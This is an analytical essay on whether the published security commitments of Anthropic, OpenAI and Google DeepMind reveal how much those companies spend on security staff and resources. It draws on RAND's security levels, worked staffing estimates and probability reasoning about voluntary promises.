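# What AI developers' security commitments reveal about their security staffing and spending

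## The three frameworks and what counts as security resourcing

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the companies that build the most capable AI models, each publish a document on how they will handle dangerous abilities in those models. Part of each document covers security, meaning how well the company will protect its models from theft and tampering. The companies describe this protection in some detail but say very little about the people and money behind it. An outsider who wants to know how seriously a company staffs and funds its security therefore has to infer it from these promises, and that inference may not be reliable.

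### Model weights and why their theft matters

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers, and they hold everything the model can do. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, explains why a thief would want the weights more than anything else a developer owns. Producing them takes data, research and a great deal of computing power. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model costs almost nothing by comparison, less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words) by RAND's estimate. These prices are now old, but the argument rests on the gap between them. The thief also needs the model's architecture, meaning its structure before training, but may be able to work that out from the weights.

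Theft of model weights is a commercial loss, but it also concerns the public because the thief can evade the developer's safeguards. A company can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor how customers use it and close the accounts of people who abuse it. Someone with a private copy is not monitored and may also be able to remove the trained refusals, a danger that Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives as the reason for protecting weights. The developer also cannot take the copy back. RAND counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing reports about Meta and Mistral.

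Model weights take up terabytes, so a company has some chance of noticing if someone transfers them out of its systems. Research ideas are harder to protect. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, points out that some can leak in a brief conversation. The three companies' security promises mostly concern weights.

### How a capability threshold triggers a security standard

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities are dangerous and which protections they call for. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) traces the practice to September 2023. Sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, four more joined them later, and twelve had published one by December 2025. The frameworks began as voluntary, but GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that they have since served as a foundation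 for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

The frameworks consist mostly of if-then rules. When a model reaches a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability, stronger protections apply. A framework's security standard specifies either the attackers the company must withstand or the controls it must run.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, a model crosses the "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with what the novice could have done with the tools of 2021. Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs automated tests that serve as indicators of this ability and compiles the scores in a report. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders, reads the report and judges whether the model has crossed the threshold. If it has, OpenAI must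 have security controls that meet its High standard, which an appendix describes as a list of practices. A model crosses the "Critical" threshold if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new biological agent. OpenAI had written no security standard for that level when it published this version, and committed to halting further development of such a model until it had written one.

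So each company decides both whether a model is dangerous enough to need the standard and whether the company's own security meets it. The three companies differ in who makes the second decision internally.

### The three documents

Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 19 September 2023. The version in force appears to be the ninth, 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic reports every three to six months on the risks of its models and the protections around them, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether that assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that can demand an outside review, are told afterwards. They must explicitly approve the decision only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on a comparison with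 the risks that other developers' models already pose. The current policy also separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the most demanding security language is in the industry recommendations. Anthropic itself commits to keeping protections at least as strong as those it built under the ASL-3 Security Standard, which appeared in versions 2.0 to 2.2 and was aimed at most non-state attackers who try to steal model weights.

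OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, appears to be the latest public text, but it may have been replaced or may soon be, since Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules. Under version 2, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and "OpenAI Leadership", which OpenAI defines as the chief executive or the chief executive's designee, makes the decisions. Leadership appoints the group's members and can decide without them. The board can reverse Leadership's decisions.

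Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, and version 3.1, of 17 April 2026, appears to be the current one. It is harder to tell who decides under this framework, because Google DeepMind assigns the approval of deployments to "the appropriate governance function" without naming it. The company recommends a security level for each capability threshold but can accept weaker security if it judges the protection adequate on other grounds, such as matching what other developers apply to similar models. A Substack commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the stronger security standard in this version but found the new governance section thin.

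### The RAND security levels

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both describe some of their security aims using a scale from the RAND report on model weights. RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and skill, then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, as the protection a system needs against each class. Each level includes the protections of the levels below it. OpenAI refers instead to general industry standards such as ISO 27001.

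- **SL1** should stop amateurs: hobbyist hackers, and more experienced ones who fire off untargeted attacks and see what sticks. A company gets much of this protection simply by using modern platforms and a commercial cloud provider.
- **SL2** should stop most opportunistic attacks by professionals. That includes many skilled individuals, and capable groups as long as the company is not a priority for them. It leaves out insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks for a system at this level.
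- **SL3** should stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders. RAND puts well-known criminal hacking groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees together here because defending against each takes a comparable investment.
- **SL4** should stop most standard operations by the world's leading cyber-capable institutions, such as state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies. "Standard" means the kind of operation these attackers can carry out more than a hundred times a year.
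- **SL5** should stop most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority. RAND's wording is cautious even as a definition (a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to do this), and in 2024 it judged the level unachievable. Reaching it would probably take help from the national security community.

Google DeepMind has added its own level, "Security Level 2+", which builds on SL2 with measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers.

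Each RAND level has a goal, which specifies the attacker the system should stop, and a benchmark, which lists the concrete measures RAND estimated to be the minimum for reaching that goal. RAND drew up the benchmarks after interviewing some thirty experts. It offers them as information for security teams and disclaims any use of them as a compliance regime. Google DeepMind adopts the goals but explicitly leaves out the benchmarks, so readers can't assume that Google runs the measures RAND lists for level 3 when a Google model calls for "security level 3".

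### Resourcing, and three kinds of statement about security

Resourcing here means the staff, money, computing power and engineering time that a company gives to security. Staff and money include people on call at night and outside specialists paid to attack the company's systems. Computing power counts because monitoring can use a lot of it. Anthropic, for example, plans to have AI systems analyse logs of all its critical development work for signs of trouble. Engineering time goes into tasks such as rebuilding research tools so that scientists can work without accessing the weights directly.

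Even this broad definition leaves out lost productivity. RAND warns that SL4 demands significantly more compromises on productivity and convenience than the levels below it, but the day a researcher spends waiting for access appears in no security budget. The definition is also hard to apply at Google, where DeepMind's models rely on security infrastructure that serves the whole company, so it would be hard to say which security engineers to count.

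Companies make three different kinds of statement about their security:

- **Inputs** are what the company puts in. "We employ 80 security engineers" would be a statement about inputs.
- **Controls** are the measures it runs, such as encrypting the weights or logging every access to them.
- **Results** are the attackers it can withstand. "Our systems would stop a criminal syndicate" is a claim about results.

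OpenAI's High standard is mainly a list of controls, while Google DeepMind's security levels are goals for results, with some example controls. Even if a company can stop a criminal syndicate, we can't reliably infer that it runs serious controls or pays a lot of people to run them, though sometimes both will be true.

Under two-person approval, no employee, however senior, can access model weights until a colleague approves the request. RAND lists this multiparty authorization among its SL3 measures. Anthropic (2026) includes it in a non-binding plan from October 2024 that remains on its policy page. An employee who needs the weights would have to give a justification, respond to a prompt on a hardware security device and obtain approval, then would receive temporary access with the fewest permissions the task requires.

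Two companies could truthfully announce this control in the same words after putting very different resources into it. One might switch on an approval setting in access software it already owns, which takes an engineer a week. The other might spend a year rebuilding its research tools so that hardly anyone needs the weights, then staff a team to scrutinise the few remaining requests. The second company may have used a hundred times the resources of the first, but readers could not tell that from the announcements.

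The results of an approval process can differ just as much. They depend heavily on how many people may request access and how many may approve it. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should have access. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless that number falls to roughly the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Approval also adds little security if colleagues grant requests out of habit, and it does nothing to protect a second copy of the weights on a server outside the approval system. RAND says that investment against one category of attack does not compensate for a gap in another, so a company could spend heavily, run an excellent approval process and still have its weights stolen another way.

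At higher security levels, it is less clear what the controls would achieve. RAND's experts largely agreed on which measures belong in SL1 and SL2, but their views on stopping the most capable states ranged from the claim that the SL3 measures would be enough to the claim that no system could ever present a serious obstacle. A company's stated aim of reaching SL4 therefore leaves open what it would have to build, and so how much it would have to spend.

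The main text of Anthropic's current policy, OpenAI's version 2 and Google DeepMind's version 3.1 give no budget or headcount for security, either of which would at least show what the company puts into it. The closest is a staffing figure in earlier versions of Anthropic's policy. The current documents mostly just assign responsibility for resources. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer must oversee "the allocation of sufficient resources", and OpenAI's leadership is responsible for "resourcing the implementation" of the framework. Google DeepMind lists dedicated insider-risk teams and round-the-clock incident response as examples of what Security Level 2+ may include, but doesn't give the size of the teams.

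RAND's scale cannot fill the gap, because its entries on the security team give no numbers either. SL2 calls for "constant availability of qualified personnel". SL3 calls for more capacity than SL2 and experience of advanced, persistent attackers. SL4 calls for more capacity than SL3 and the ability to discover software flaws that nobody has reported.

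## The case that a demanding standard implies heavy spending

Even if a company publishes no security budget, its security standard may give outsiders a rough idea of how large the budget must be. A company that can really stop a criminal syndicate must have paid for whatever it takes to stop one. The argument has four steps:

1. The company names the attackers it will withstand.
2. Withstanding those attackers takes certain controls.
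3. People have to build, run and check the controls, with tools that the company must buy or write.
4. The people and tools cost money.

RAND and Anthropic have both made claims that support parts of this argument, but the argument as a whole is a reconstruction. It also assumes that the company means what it says, which has to be argued separately.

### From a named attacker to an engineering bill

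A handful of cheap controls would do little to protect a company's model weights, because a thief needs only one route that works. The company has to cover every route open to the attackers it has named. RAND catalogued 38 ways to steal model weights, from exploiting out-of-date software to bribing an employee, and found real-world cases for the vast majority of them. Some cost the attacker very little, such as using a $180 USB cable that can give full remote control of a device. More capable attackers also have more routes. RAND estimates that eight of the 38 are probably out of reach for criminal syndicates and insiders but feasible for state-backed attackers.

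A single control can show why this costs engineering time. Under RAND's benchmark for SL3, even authorised researchers can't read the weights directly, because anyone who can read them can copy them. One alternative is to let researchers run whatever code they like on the server that holds the weights, but cap how much data can come out. RAND's example is a cap of 400 kilobytes an hour. That works out at about 3.5 gigabytes a year, so copying a one-terabyte model would take more than 280 years. (RAND advises assuming that a thief could make do with a tenth of the data or less, which would cut this to 28 years at most.)

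The cap on outgoing bandwidth may itself be cheap, but many existing research workflows, including popular debugging software, rely on full access to the weights. Engineers therefore have to rebuild the tools, or researchers have to do without them. Anthropic listed bandwidth limits among the security measures in its report on ASL-3 protections, so it has presumably faced some version of this problem.

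### What the October 2024 list would take to run

Two-person approval is one item in the non-binding plan that Anthropic published in October 2024. The plan lists the security controls that Anthropic intended for ASL-3, many of them already in place. It has 17 entries, which fall into seven groups by function:

| Function | Planned controls | Work that recurs |
|---|---|---|
| Access to weights and secrets (3 entries) | Clearance levels and compartments; research tools that don't expose the weights; approval by a colleague for access to weights | Deciding who may see what, handling requests, maintaining the tools |
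| Software and devices (6) | Software inventory; scanning of outside code; records of where software came from; only approved programs on staff machines; prompt updates; vetted hardware suppliers | Reviewing new software, chasing out-of-date machines, following up newly reported flaws |
| Cloud infrastructure (2) | Infrastructure defined in code; audits of cloud settings | Reviewing every change, fixing what the audits find |
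| Detection (3) | Central log analysis; monitoring of access to weights; decoys such as fake weights | Writing detection rules, investigating alerts, keeping decoys realistic |
| Testing and expertise (1) | Outside specialists who simulate attacks; an in-house security team | Commissioning tests, repairing the weaknesses they expose |
| Physical security (1) | Sweeps for listening devices and intruders; staged break-ins | Repeating the sweeps and tests |
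| Oversight (1) | An Executive Risk Council | Periodic reviews of the security programme |

Almost all of this requires ongoing spending. A software inventory goes out of date as soon as a developer installs something new. A decoy is useless unless someone responds when an intruder touches it, and it may not help much even then. RAND includes decoys in its SL3 benchmark but notes that many experts think they don't work.

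The entry on the in-house team is the most direct evidence about staffing. Anthropic wanted expertise in insider risk, incident response, secure design and defending against advanced, persistent attackers. One person might cover two of these, but it would be hard to hire someone who could do all four well, let alone all at once during an attack.

Anthropic reported more than 100 security controls when it activated the ASL-3 protections in May 2025. One entry on the October list could easily contain a dozen controls, so the higher count doesn't necessarily mean the programme had grown sixfold. But it does make it less plausible that a few engineers were running the whole programme alongside other work.

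### A minimum number of staff

The list also allows a rough calculation of the fewest people who could run such a programme. Keeping one seat in front of the monitoring screens filled at all hours means covering 168 hours a week. If each person works 40 hours a week, that takes 168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 people. If a fifth of paid time goes to leave and training, each person covers only 32 hours, and the seat needs 168 ÷ 32 = 5.25 people.

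The 40-hour week, the fifth of working time set aside for leave and training, and the seat itself are all assumptions. Anthropic's list calls for both manual and automated analysis of logs but gives no hours, so it is not evidence that Anthropic staffs such a seat.

Suppose access, software and devices, cloud infrastructure, testing and physical security each need one person at work during office hours. With the same allowance for leave and training, each post takes 1.25 people, so the five take 6.25. Adding the monitoring seat brings the total to 11.5 people. Oversight needs no extra staff if existing executives do it. At an assumed cost of $500,000 per person, including pay and overheads, the team would cost $5.75 million a year. That is under 3% of the nearly $200 million that Google's Gemini Ultra reportedly cost to train.

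Some readings of the controls require more staff. RAND's SL3 benchmark suggests sweeping the premises for intruders as often as every hour, which requires someone on site day and night. Filling the physical security post then takes 5.25 people instead of 1.25, which raises the total to 15.5, and each additional site adds more.

Even so, a team of 11.5 would be about 0.4% of the staff at a company of 3,000, which isn't heavy spending. The figure is so low because the method counts positions, regardless of how much work each involves. One person can't plausibly keep thousands of laptops up to date, scan all the outside code and vet the hardware suppliers. The calculation also leaves out the engineers who build the controls.

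A company could also employ fewer people than this minimum by buying help. A security firm's night staff can watch several clients at once, and software can sift alerts before a person sees them. The calculation makes it hard to believe a company that claims to run all these controls with three people and no outside help, but it doesn't help us tell an adequate team from a generous one.

### RAND's estimates of team size and effort

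RAND's own estimates are much higher. An appendix gives team sizes for some levels, though the summary tables describe the security team only in words. At SL1 the team can be one person, and at SL2 the round-the-clock team can be outsourced. SL3 calls for at least two dozen people or 5% of the company's headcount, whichever is larger, and SL4 calls for about 100 people or more.

The 5% figure is the larger number for any company with more than 480 employees. A company of 3,000 would need 150 security staff for SL3, thirteen times the floor of 11.5. Five percent is also the bottom of the 5 to 10% range that appeared in earlier versions of Anthropic's policy. If a company said it met the SL3 benchmark in full, an outsider could infer a substantial security payroll without seeing a budget.

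That inference doesn't always hold, because a company can commit to the goal of a RAND level without committing to the benchmark, as Google DeepMind does. The 5% figure is also only RAND's judgement of what the goal requires. A company with unusually good automation might reach the goal with fewer people, while one with badly organised systems might exceed 5% and still fall short.

Headcount also becomes less informative at the top of the scale. A company with more than 2,000 employees would already need over 100 security staff for SL3, and for such a company SL4 differs mostly in the expertise those staff need. At SL3, RAND calls for at least one person with hands-on experience of attackers as capable as states, and at SL4 at least ten. Searching for unreported software flaws at SL4 also takes a significant number of top experts. Such people are presumably scarce and expensive, so two teams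 of 150 could have very different budgets.

The technical work gets harder too. RAND says the cost and effort "rise significantly" from one level to the next, though it gives no cost estimates. For SL4, a company must enforce its limits on outgoing data in hardware, which may mean changing how it sets up its data centres. Popular machine-learning software would probably fail the security review RAND has in mind, and securing or replacing it would take a very significant effort. RAND also expects a company at this level to spend a "nonnegligible" part of its annual budget on information security and to let the security team veto product decisions.

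Time may be a tighter constraint than money. RAND warns that some measures for its higher security levels may take years, and that a company that must climb several levels quickly may need to start the slowest measures while it is still finishing the basics. RAND also argued in 2024 that if AI capabilities advanced rapidly, adequate security would need investments "well beyond what the default trajectory appears to be". RAND therefore holds that strong security is expensive, but it does not claim that a company that announces a strong standard must already be paying for it.

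A commitment to reach SL5 is weaker evidence of a company's own spending than a commitment to a lower level. The Institute for Progress (IFP) has proposed a national effort over two to three years to make SL5 possible, with the White House coordinating the defence, energy and intelligence agencies. If the government did much of the work, a company could reach SL5 partly on public money. The requirements are also still under development, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* presents a first revision of them. An outsider can reasonably conclude from a company's SL5 goal that somebody will have to spend a great deal, but not who will spend it or when.

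### The policy as a forcing function

Anthropic has claimed that its policy, besides setting a standard for protections, helped to get them built. In a post explaining the 2026 rewrite, it said it had hoped the original policy would act as an "internal forcing function". The company would have to treat important safeguards as requirements for training or launching new models, which would make their importance clear to a growing workforce and speed up the work. Anthropic considers this part of the policy a success.

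If a company can't launch a model until its security work is done, even a manager who cares only about revenue has a reason to fund that work. To use invented numbers, suppose an extra $30 million would let the security team finish two months sooner, and each month's delay to the launch costs the company $50 million. Spending the $30 million would then save $100 million. If the model could launch without the security work, that work would have to compete with every other project for funding.

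Anthropic's evidence for this is less relevant to security than it first appears. The example in its post is a set of classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. These belong to the deployment half of ASL-3, which deals with misuse by customers, rather than the half that protects weights from theft. On ASL-3 as a whole, Anthropic says only that implementation proved feasible and that it activated the protections in May 2025. Anthropic is also judging its own policy. It had commercial reasons to protect its weights anyway, so it's hard to tell how many of the controls it would have built without the policy.

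Anthropic also says it implemented the ASL-3 safeguards "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company", which weakens the inference from a demanding standard to heavy spending. A reasonable cost could still be tens of millions of dollars for a company of Anthropic's size, but the phrase suggests that ASL-3 did not seriously strain the business. Anthropic expects that higher levels might strain it seriously.

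A demanding standard can also discourage a company from declaring that it applies. According to GovAI's analysis, this was one reason for the rewrite: reaching a higher capability threshold would have triggered very costly protections or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached one. This supports the claim that demanding standards are expensive, since a trivial cost would not have created that incentive. But it also means that the company can avoid the expense by deciding that the standard doesn't apply yet.

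### Why breaking a public promise might cost more than keeping it

A sceptic can accept that a standard would be expensive to meet and still doubt that the company is meeting it. The usual answer is that a public promise lets other people hold the company to it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy "a public commitment" not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safety and security measures. If Anthropic had quietly skipped the security work, it would have risked being held to account for breaking that commitment, as well as a theft. This argument is also a reconstruction, though Anthropic has described some of the mechanisms the argument depends on.

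Suppose a company could save $20 million by cutting corners on its security standard, but would lose $500 million in business if anyone found out. Cutting corners then pays only if the chance of exposure is below 4%, so even a fairly small chance should be enough to make the company meet the standard. But exposure depends on someone being able to see the gap between the standard and what the company does.

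Employees are in the best position to see whether a company is keeping its security commitments. They know whether the approval system works and whether anyone reads the logs, and those who joined partly because of the company's safety promises may object or leave if it breaks them. In March 2026 Anthropic published an updated policy on reporting breaches of its framework, which protects those who report them and lets staff ask informally about possible violations. The company also disclosed in October 2024 that it had completed one round of model evaluations three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others. Those lapses were in model testing and were easy to admit. A company may find it much harder to admit that it hasn't built a security control to protect its most valuable asset.

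Customers see less, but large ones can ask for evidence before they sign. In its recommendations on securing frontier models, Anthropic proposed that governments make certain security practices a condition of contracts with AI companies and cloud providers. Because many AI developers use American cloud services, it argued, these conditions would work much like market-wide regulation and could take effect sooner. The proposal describes how customers could enforce a standard, but it isn't evidence that they do. Regulators add pressure where the law penalises false statements about safety.

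This argument is strongest when a commitment is firm enough to break. Since February 2026, Anthropic has put much of its forward planning into a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety and security goals that it says are not hard commitments. It promises to grade its progress publicly and hopes the goals will push the company to act as its old policy did. Missing a goal would still be embarrassing, but Anthropic could truthfully say it had not broken a commitment.

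## The case that a standard without figures or attestation reveals little

A company's promise to meet a strict security standard may reveal almost nothing about its security budget, even if the standard is expensive to meet. Outsiders can rarely check how strictly the company interprets its own standard, and a company with an understaffed security team may want credit for publishing one just as much as a well-staffed company does.

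### Wording that fits many budgets

The cost of two-person approval can vary widely from one company to another, and so can the cost of meeting a whole standard. Some of the best evidence comes from Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3 of Anthropic's policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he admits that there was confusion about what the ASL-3 Security Standard was for. It could be read as achievable but not very ambitious, or as ambitious but, he thinks, not reasonably achievable. If people who worked on the standard could read it in both ways, an outsider can't expect to work out a budget from it.

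Karnofsky thinks the standard led to "more aggressive capacity building for security", which supports the idea that standards increase spending. But much of the effort went into a few measures, especially the limits on outgoing bandwidth. A reader of the standard in 2024 could not have known which measures Anthropic would favour or how much it would spend on the rest.

The newer promises leave just as much room. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company plans to "resource and complete" significant "moonshot" research projects on stopping the world's best-resourced attackers. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it had launched the projects and replaced the launch goal with more detailed ones. Three engineers could launch a project, and so could fifty. (OpenAI's aim to "sufficiently minimize" risks fixes no quantity either, and ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote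 its Preparedness Framework*, complained that its sections on safeguards mostly omit any level of assurance.)

A company could narrow this range without revealing anything useful to an attacker. GovAI suggested that Anthropic commit to minimum staffing or investment for its Roadmap goals, and thought such commitments would cost relatively little.

### The company judges its own compliance

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy drops the escalating levels of protection in earlier versions. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic asks developers for a "strong argument" that, for example, theft of their model weights won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. Anthropic promises to meet this test for its most capable models if it has a clear lead over competitors. Otherwise, it expects to meet the test for some risks but doesn't guarantee it.

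Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and also decides what counts as one, and that a company can always convince itself if the decision matters enough to it. He thinks the old levels were meant to make Anthropic build the protections even when they proved expensive, or at least admit that it hadn't. He adds that even people who trust Anthropic to judge its own arguments may not want OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI to do the same. GovAI, though fairly positive about version 3 overall, shares the worry and describes Anthropic as "grading its own homework".

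The objection applies directly to budgets. Suppose a head of security asks for 40 more engineers and the company offers 10. The chief executive would have to find the money for the other 30, and also has the final say on whether the company's protections are adequate with 10. Even honest, reasonable people who are trying to control costs may find the argument for 10 more persuasive than an outsider would.

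Karnofsky replies that a fixed list of protections makes sense only when people know what belongs on it. He thinks they know this at least moderately well for ASL-3, but much less well for the protections that more capable models will need. If governments wanted to regulate, he would recommend something like American drug regulation, where developers make the case for safety in whatever way they can and a regulator judges it. Anthropic accepts in its policy that third parties should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate. Both sides therefore agree that self-assessment would be a poor permanent arrangement.

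For now, the defenders rely on openness. Karnofsky expects Anthropic to be more honest in its Risk Reports now that an unwelcome conclusion no longer has drastic consequences for the company. He also describes a useful habit that developed around its report on ASL-3 protections. When someone proposed changing a safeguard, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in the next update. Anthropic must now show unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees. It has also agreed to let six METR staff work inside the company, according to appdated's *Transparenz versus Geschäftsgeheimnisse*, although it still chooses its own reviewers.

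This explains well why somebody has to exercise judgement, but it does less to help an outsider who wants to know whether the security team is big enough. The outside review that Anthropic commissions roughly once a year covers whether it followed its main procedures, "not substantive outcomes", so the company could pass with a team that was far too small. Karnofsky acknowledges that these policies get most of their effect from people inside the company who take them seriously. He may well be right, but outsiders then have to trust those people, which a published standard was meant to make less necessary.

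Mowshowitz acknowledges that having a government judge the arguments instead would also be dangerous, because it could use its veto over new models as leverage. He concludes that the wording has to be more concrete until there is a process people can trust.

### A text the company can change

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may not learn of a weaker standard until it already applies. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, as long as overall risk does not rise, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

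One commenter on Karnofsky's post argued that this makes the commitments meaningless. In the commenter's view, Anthropic's old promise to pause really depended on whether its leaders thought pausing was a good idea, because they would change the policy if they didn't.

A company's power to revise a standard also weakens the link between the standard and the budget well before the company uses that power. If a future standard would take two years of engineering to meet, but the managers who control the money expect the company to soften it within one, they have little reason to start hiring. The posts could stay empty for a year while the demanding standard remained in place, and an outsider who read only the standard would conclude that the company was spending heavily.

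Karnofsky doesn't accept that Anthropic can revise its policy whenever it likes. He began pushing for version 3 in February 2025, and it took effect a year later after what he calls a "very long and effortful process". But four further revisions followed within five months, so smaller changes clearly move faster. The difficulty of revising the policy makes it fairly likely that a control Anthropic describes today will still be there next month, but it gives much less assurance about a security level that the company may need in 2028.

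### Why a thinly staffed company would publish too

A strong standard can reassure customers, attract recruits and keep critics quiet before anyone knows whether the company will meet it. Writing one takes some staff time and legal advice, which cost far less than a security programme.

The dispute over Anthropic's old policy gives some idea of how large the benefits can be. In his companion post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust*, Mowshowitz quotes Oliver Habryka, a critic who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka thinks they gained enormously from saying so, because people who might have objected to their work left them alone. Karnofsky guesses that there is some truth in such complaints, but he is surprised to have seen so few specifics about who promised what and who made important plans because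 of it. The size of the benefit is therefore uncertain, but it did not depend on how many security engineers Anthropic employed.

Companies also have a legal reason to publish. OpenAI (2026) issued a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices align with legal requirements in California and the European Union. If the law requires every large developer to publish a framework, publishing one no longer distinguishes a careful company from a careless one. The content still could, because a duty to publish doesn't force a company to promise protection against criminal syndicates.

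But content is also easy to imitate. Karnofsky points out that version 3 of Anthropic's policy requires Risk Reports and Roadmaps but "doesn't force us to make either one good". He hopes companies that copy the policy will feel pressure to match the quality of Anthropic's reports. A company that didn't feel this pressure could quickly copy the policy without producing good reports.

A thinly staffed company has one reason not to publish a standard, since a theft or a whistleblower might expose its understaffing. It therefore has slightly less reason to publish than a well-resourced company, and the size of that difference matters a great deal for how much publication reveals.

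### How far publication should move an estimate

Evidence should change our minds about a claim to the extent that we would be more likely to see it if the claim were true than if it were false. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a company's security is well resourced. Suppose also that 90% of companies with well-resourced security publish a demanding standard, as do 70% of the others.

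In a hypothetical group of 200 companies, 100 are well resourced and 100 are not. If 90 of the well-resourced companies and 70 of the others publish a standard, then 90 of the 160 publishers, or about 56%, are well resourced. Publication therefore raises the estimated probability that a company is well resourced by only about six percentage points, from 50% to 56%.

An audited headcount would be much more informative. Suppose 80% of the well-resourced companies could show a large one, compared with 10% of the others, a few of which might count people whose jobs barely involve security. Then 80 of the 90 companies with such a figure would be well resourced, and the estimate would rise to about 89%.

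The ratio between the two percentages does the work. In terms of odds, the rule is:

new odds = old odds × (share of well-resourced companies that show the evidence ÷ share of others that show it)

A 50% chance means odds of 1 to 1. Publishing a standard multiplies those odds by 90 ÷ 70, or about 1.29, which raises the estimate to 56%. The audited headcount multiplies them by 80 ÷ 10, or 8. If only 45% of well-resourced companies and 35% of the others published a standard, publication would still raise the estimate to 56%, because the ratio would be the same.

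| What the outsider learns (all figures invented) | Well-resourced companies | Others | Ratio | Estimate, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company publishes a demanding standard | 90% | 70% | 1.29 | 56% |
| The same, but where false promises usually come to light | 90% | 30% | 3 | 75% |
| The company shows an impressive audited headcount | 80% | 10% | 8 | 89% |
| The company publishes no demanding standard | 10% | 30% | 0.33 | 25% |

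People who expect false promises to come to light are in effect claiming that the 70% is too high, because the risk of exposure would lead fewer companies to bluff. If the figure were 30%, publication would raise the estimate to 75%, a substantial change. Much of the disagreement between the optimist and the sceptic is therefore about this one number, which is hard to measure.

Under the original assumptions, not publishing is more informative than publishing. Only 10 of the 40 companies that don't publish are well resourced, so not publishing lowers the estimated chance that a company is well resourced to 25%. This doesn't hold for missing headcounts. If hardly any company publishes one, perhaps because they all fear helping attackers, withholding it is about equally common among well-resourced and poorly resourced companies, so its absence reveals very little.

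The initial estimate also matters. Someone who starts at 20% raises their estimate only to 24% when the company publishes its standard, and to 67% on seeing the audited headcount.

An announcement can also be more convincing if it immediately puts the company's business at risk. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would keep data from customers' use of its most powerful models for 30 days, to help it spot cyberattacks. It acknowledged that this would be unpopular and posed "real risks to our business success". A company that cared little about misuse would be much less likely to do this voluntarily. But the measure concerns misuse by customers, so it is no evidence of how well Anthropic protects its model weights. Anthropic also softened the measure after some customers objected, developing an option to store the data on their own cloud services, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic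 introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*.

### Spending and security can diverge

A large budget does not prove good security either. The audited headcount in the calculation is evidence that a company has plenty of security staff, but it does not establish whether the company meets its standard.

To extend the example, suppose 60% of well-resourced companies meet their standard and 30% of the others do. Before seeing any evidence, the outsider should put the chance that the company meets its standard at 45%. The audited headcount raises the chance of good resourcing from 50% to 89%, but it raises the chance that the company meets the standard only to about 57%. (This assumes that the headcount matters only through what it reveals about resources.)

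Large security teams can fail because they have a harder job or spend their time on the wrong part of it. A company with 40 security staff and 20 employees who can reach the model weights may well do better than one with 150 security staff and 2,000 such employees, because it has far fewer accounts and laptops to defend, yet it would rank lower by headcount. An efficient company might therefore meet a demanding standard on a small budget, which is one more reason not to infer a budget from a standard.

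Anthropic's experience suggests that how a company divides its security budget can matter as much as the budget's size. Karnofsky welcomes the capacity building that came out of the ASL-3 work but has mixed feelings about the extra focus on model weights and bandwidth limits. He asks whether very strong protection for weights is worth more than less impressive security against a wider range of threats. Two companies with the same budget could answer differently, and the one that chose breadth might be safer overall despite having a weaker claim to meet its published standard.

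Money may not be enough to stop the best-resourced states. Karnofsky thinks the necessary measures would be extreme and, in the near term, incompatible with developing AI at high speed. If he is right, a company could multiply its security budget and still fall short because it wasn't willing to slow down, and its accounts wouldn't show that unwillingness.

### A yardstick for later evidence

There is a more moderate position between the optimist and the sceptic. A published standard says little about what a company spends today, but it gives outsiders something to measure later evidence against. If a criminal group steals the weights of a company that promised to withstand criminal groups, the company has failed by its own test. Without the promise, it could say that it had never claimed to be secure against such people. (Years without a known theft would be weaker evidence of success, because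 perhaps nobody tried, or nobody noticed.)

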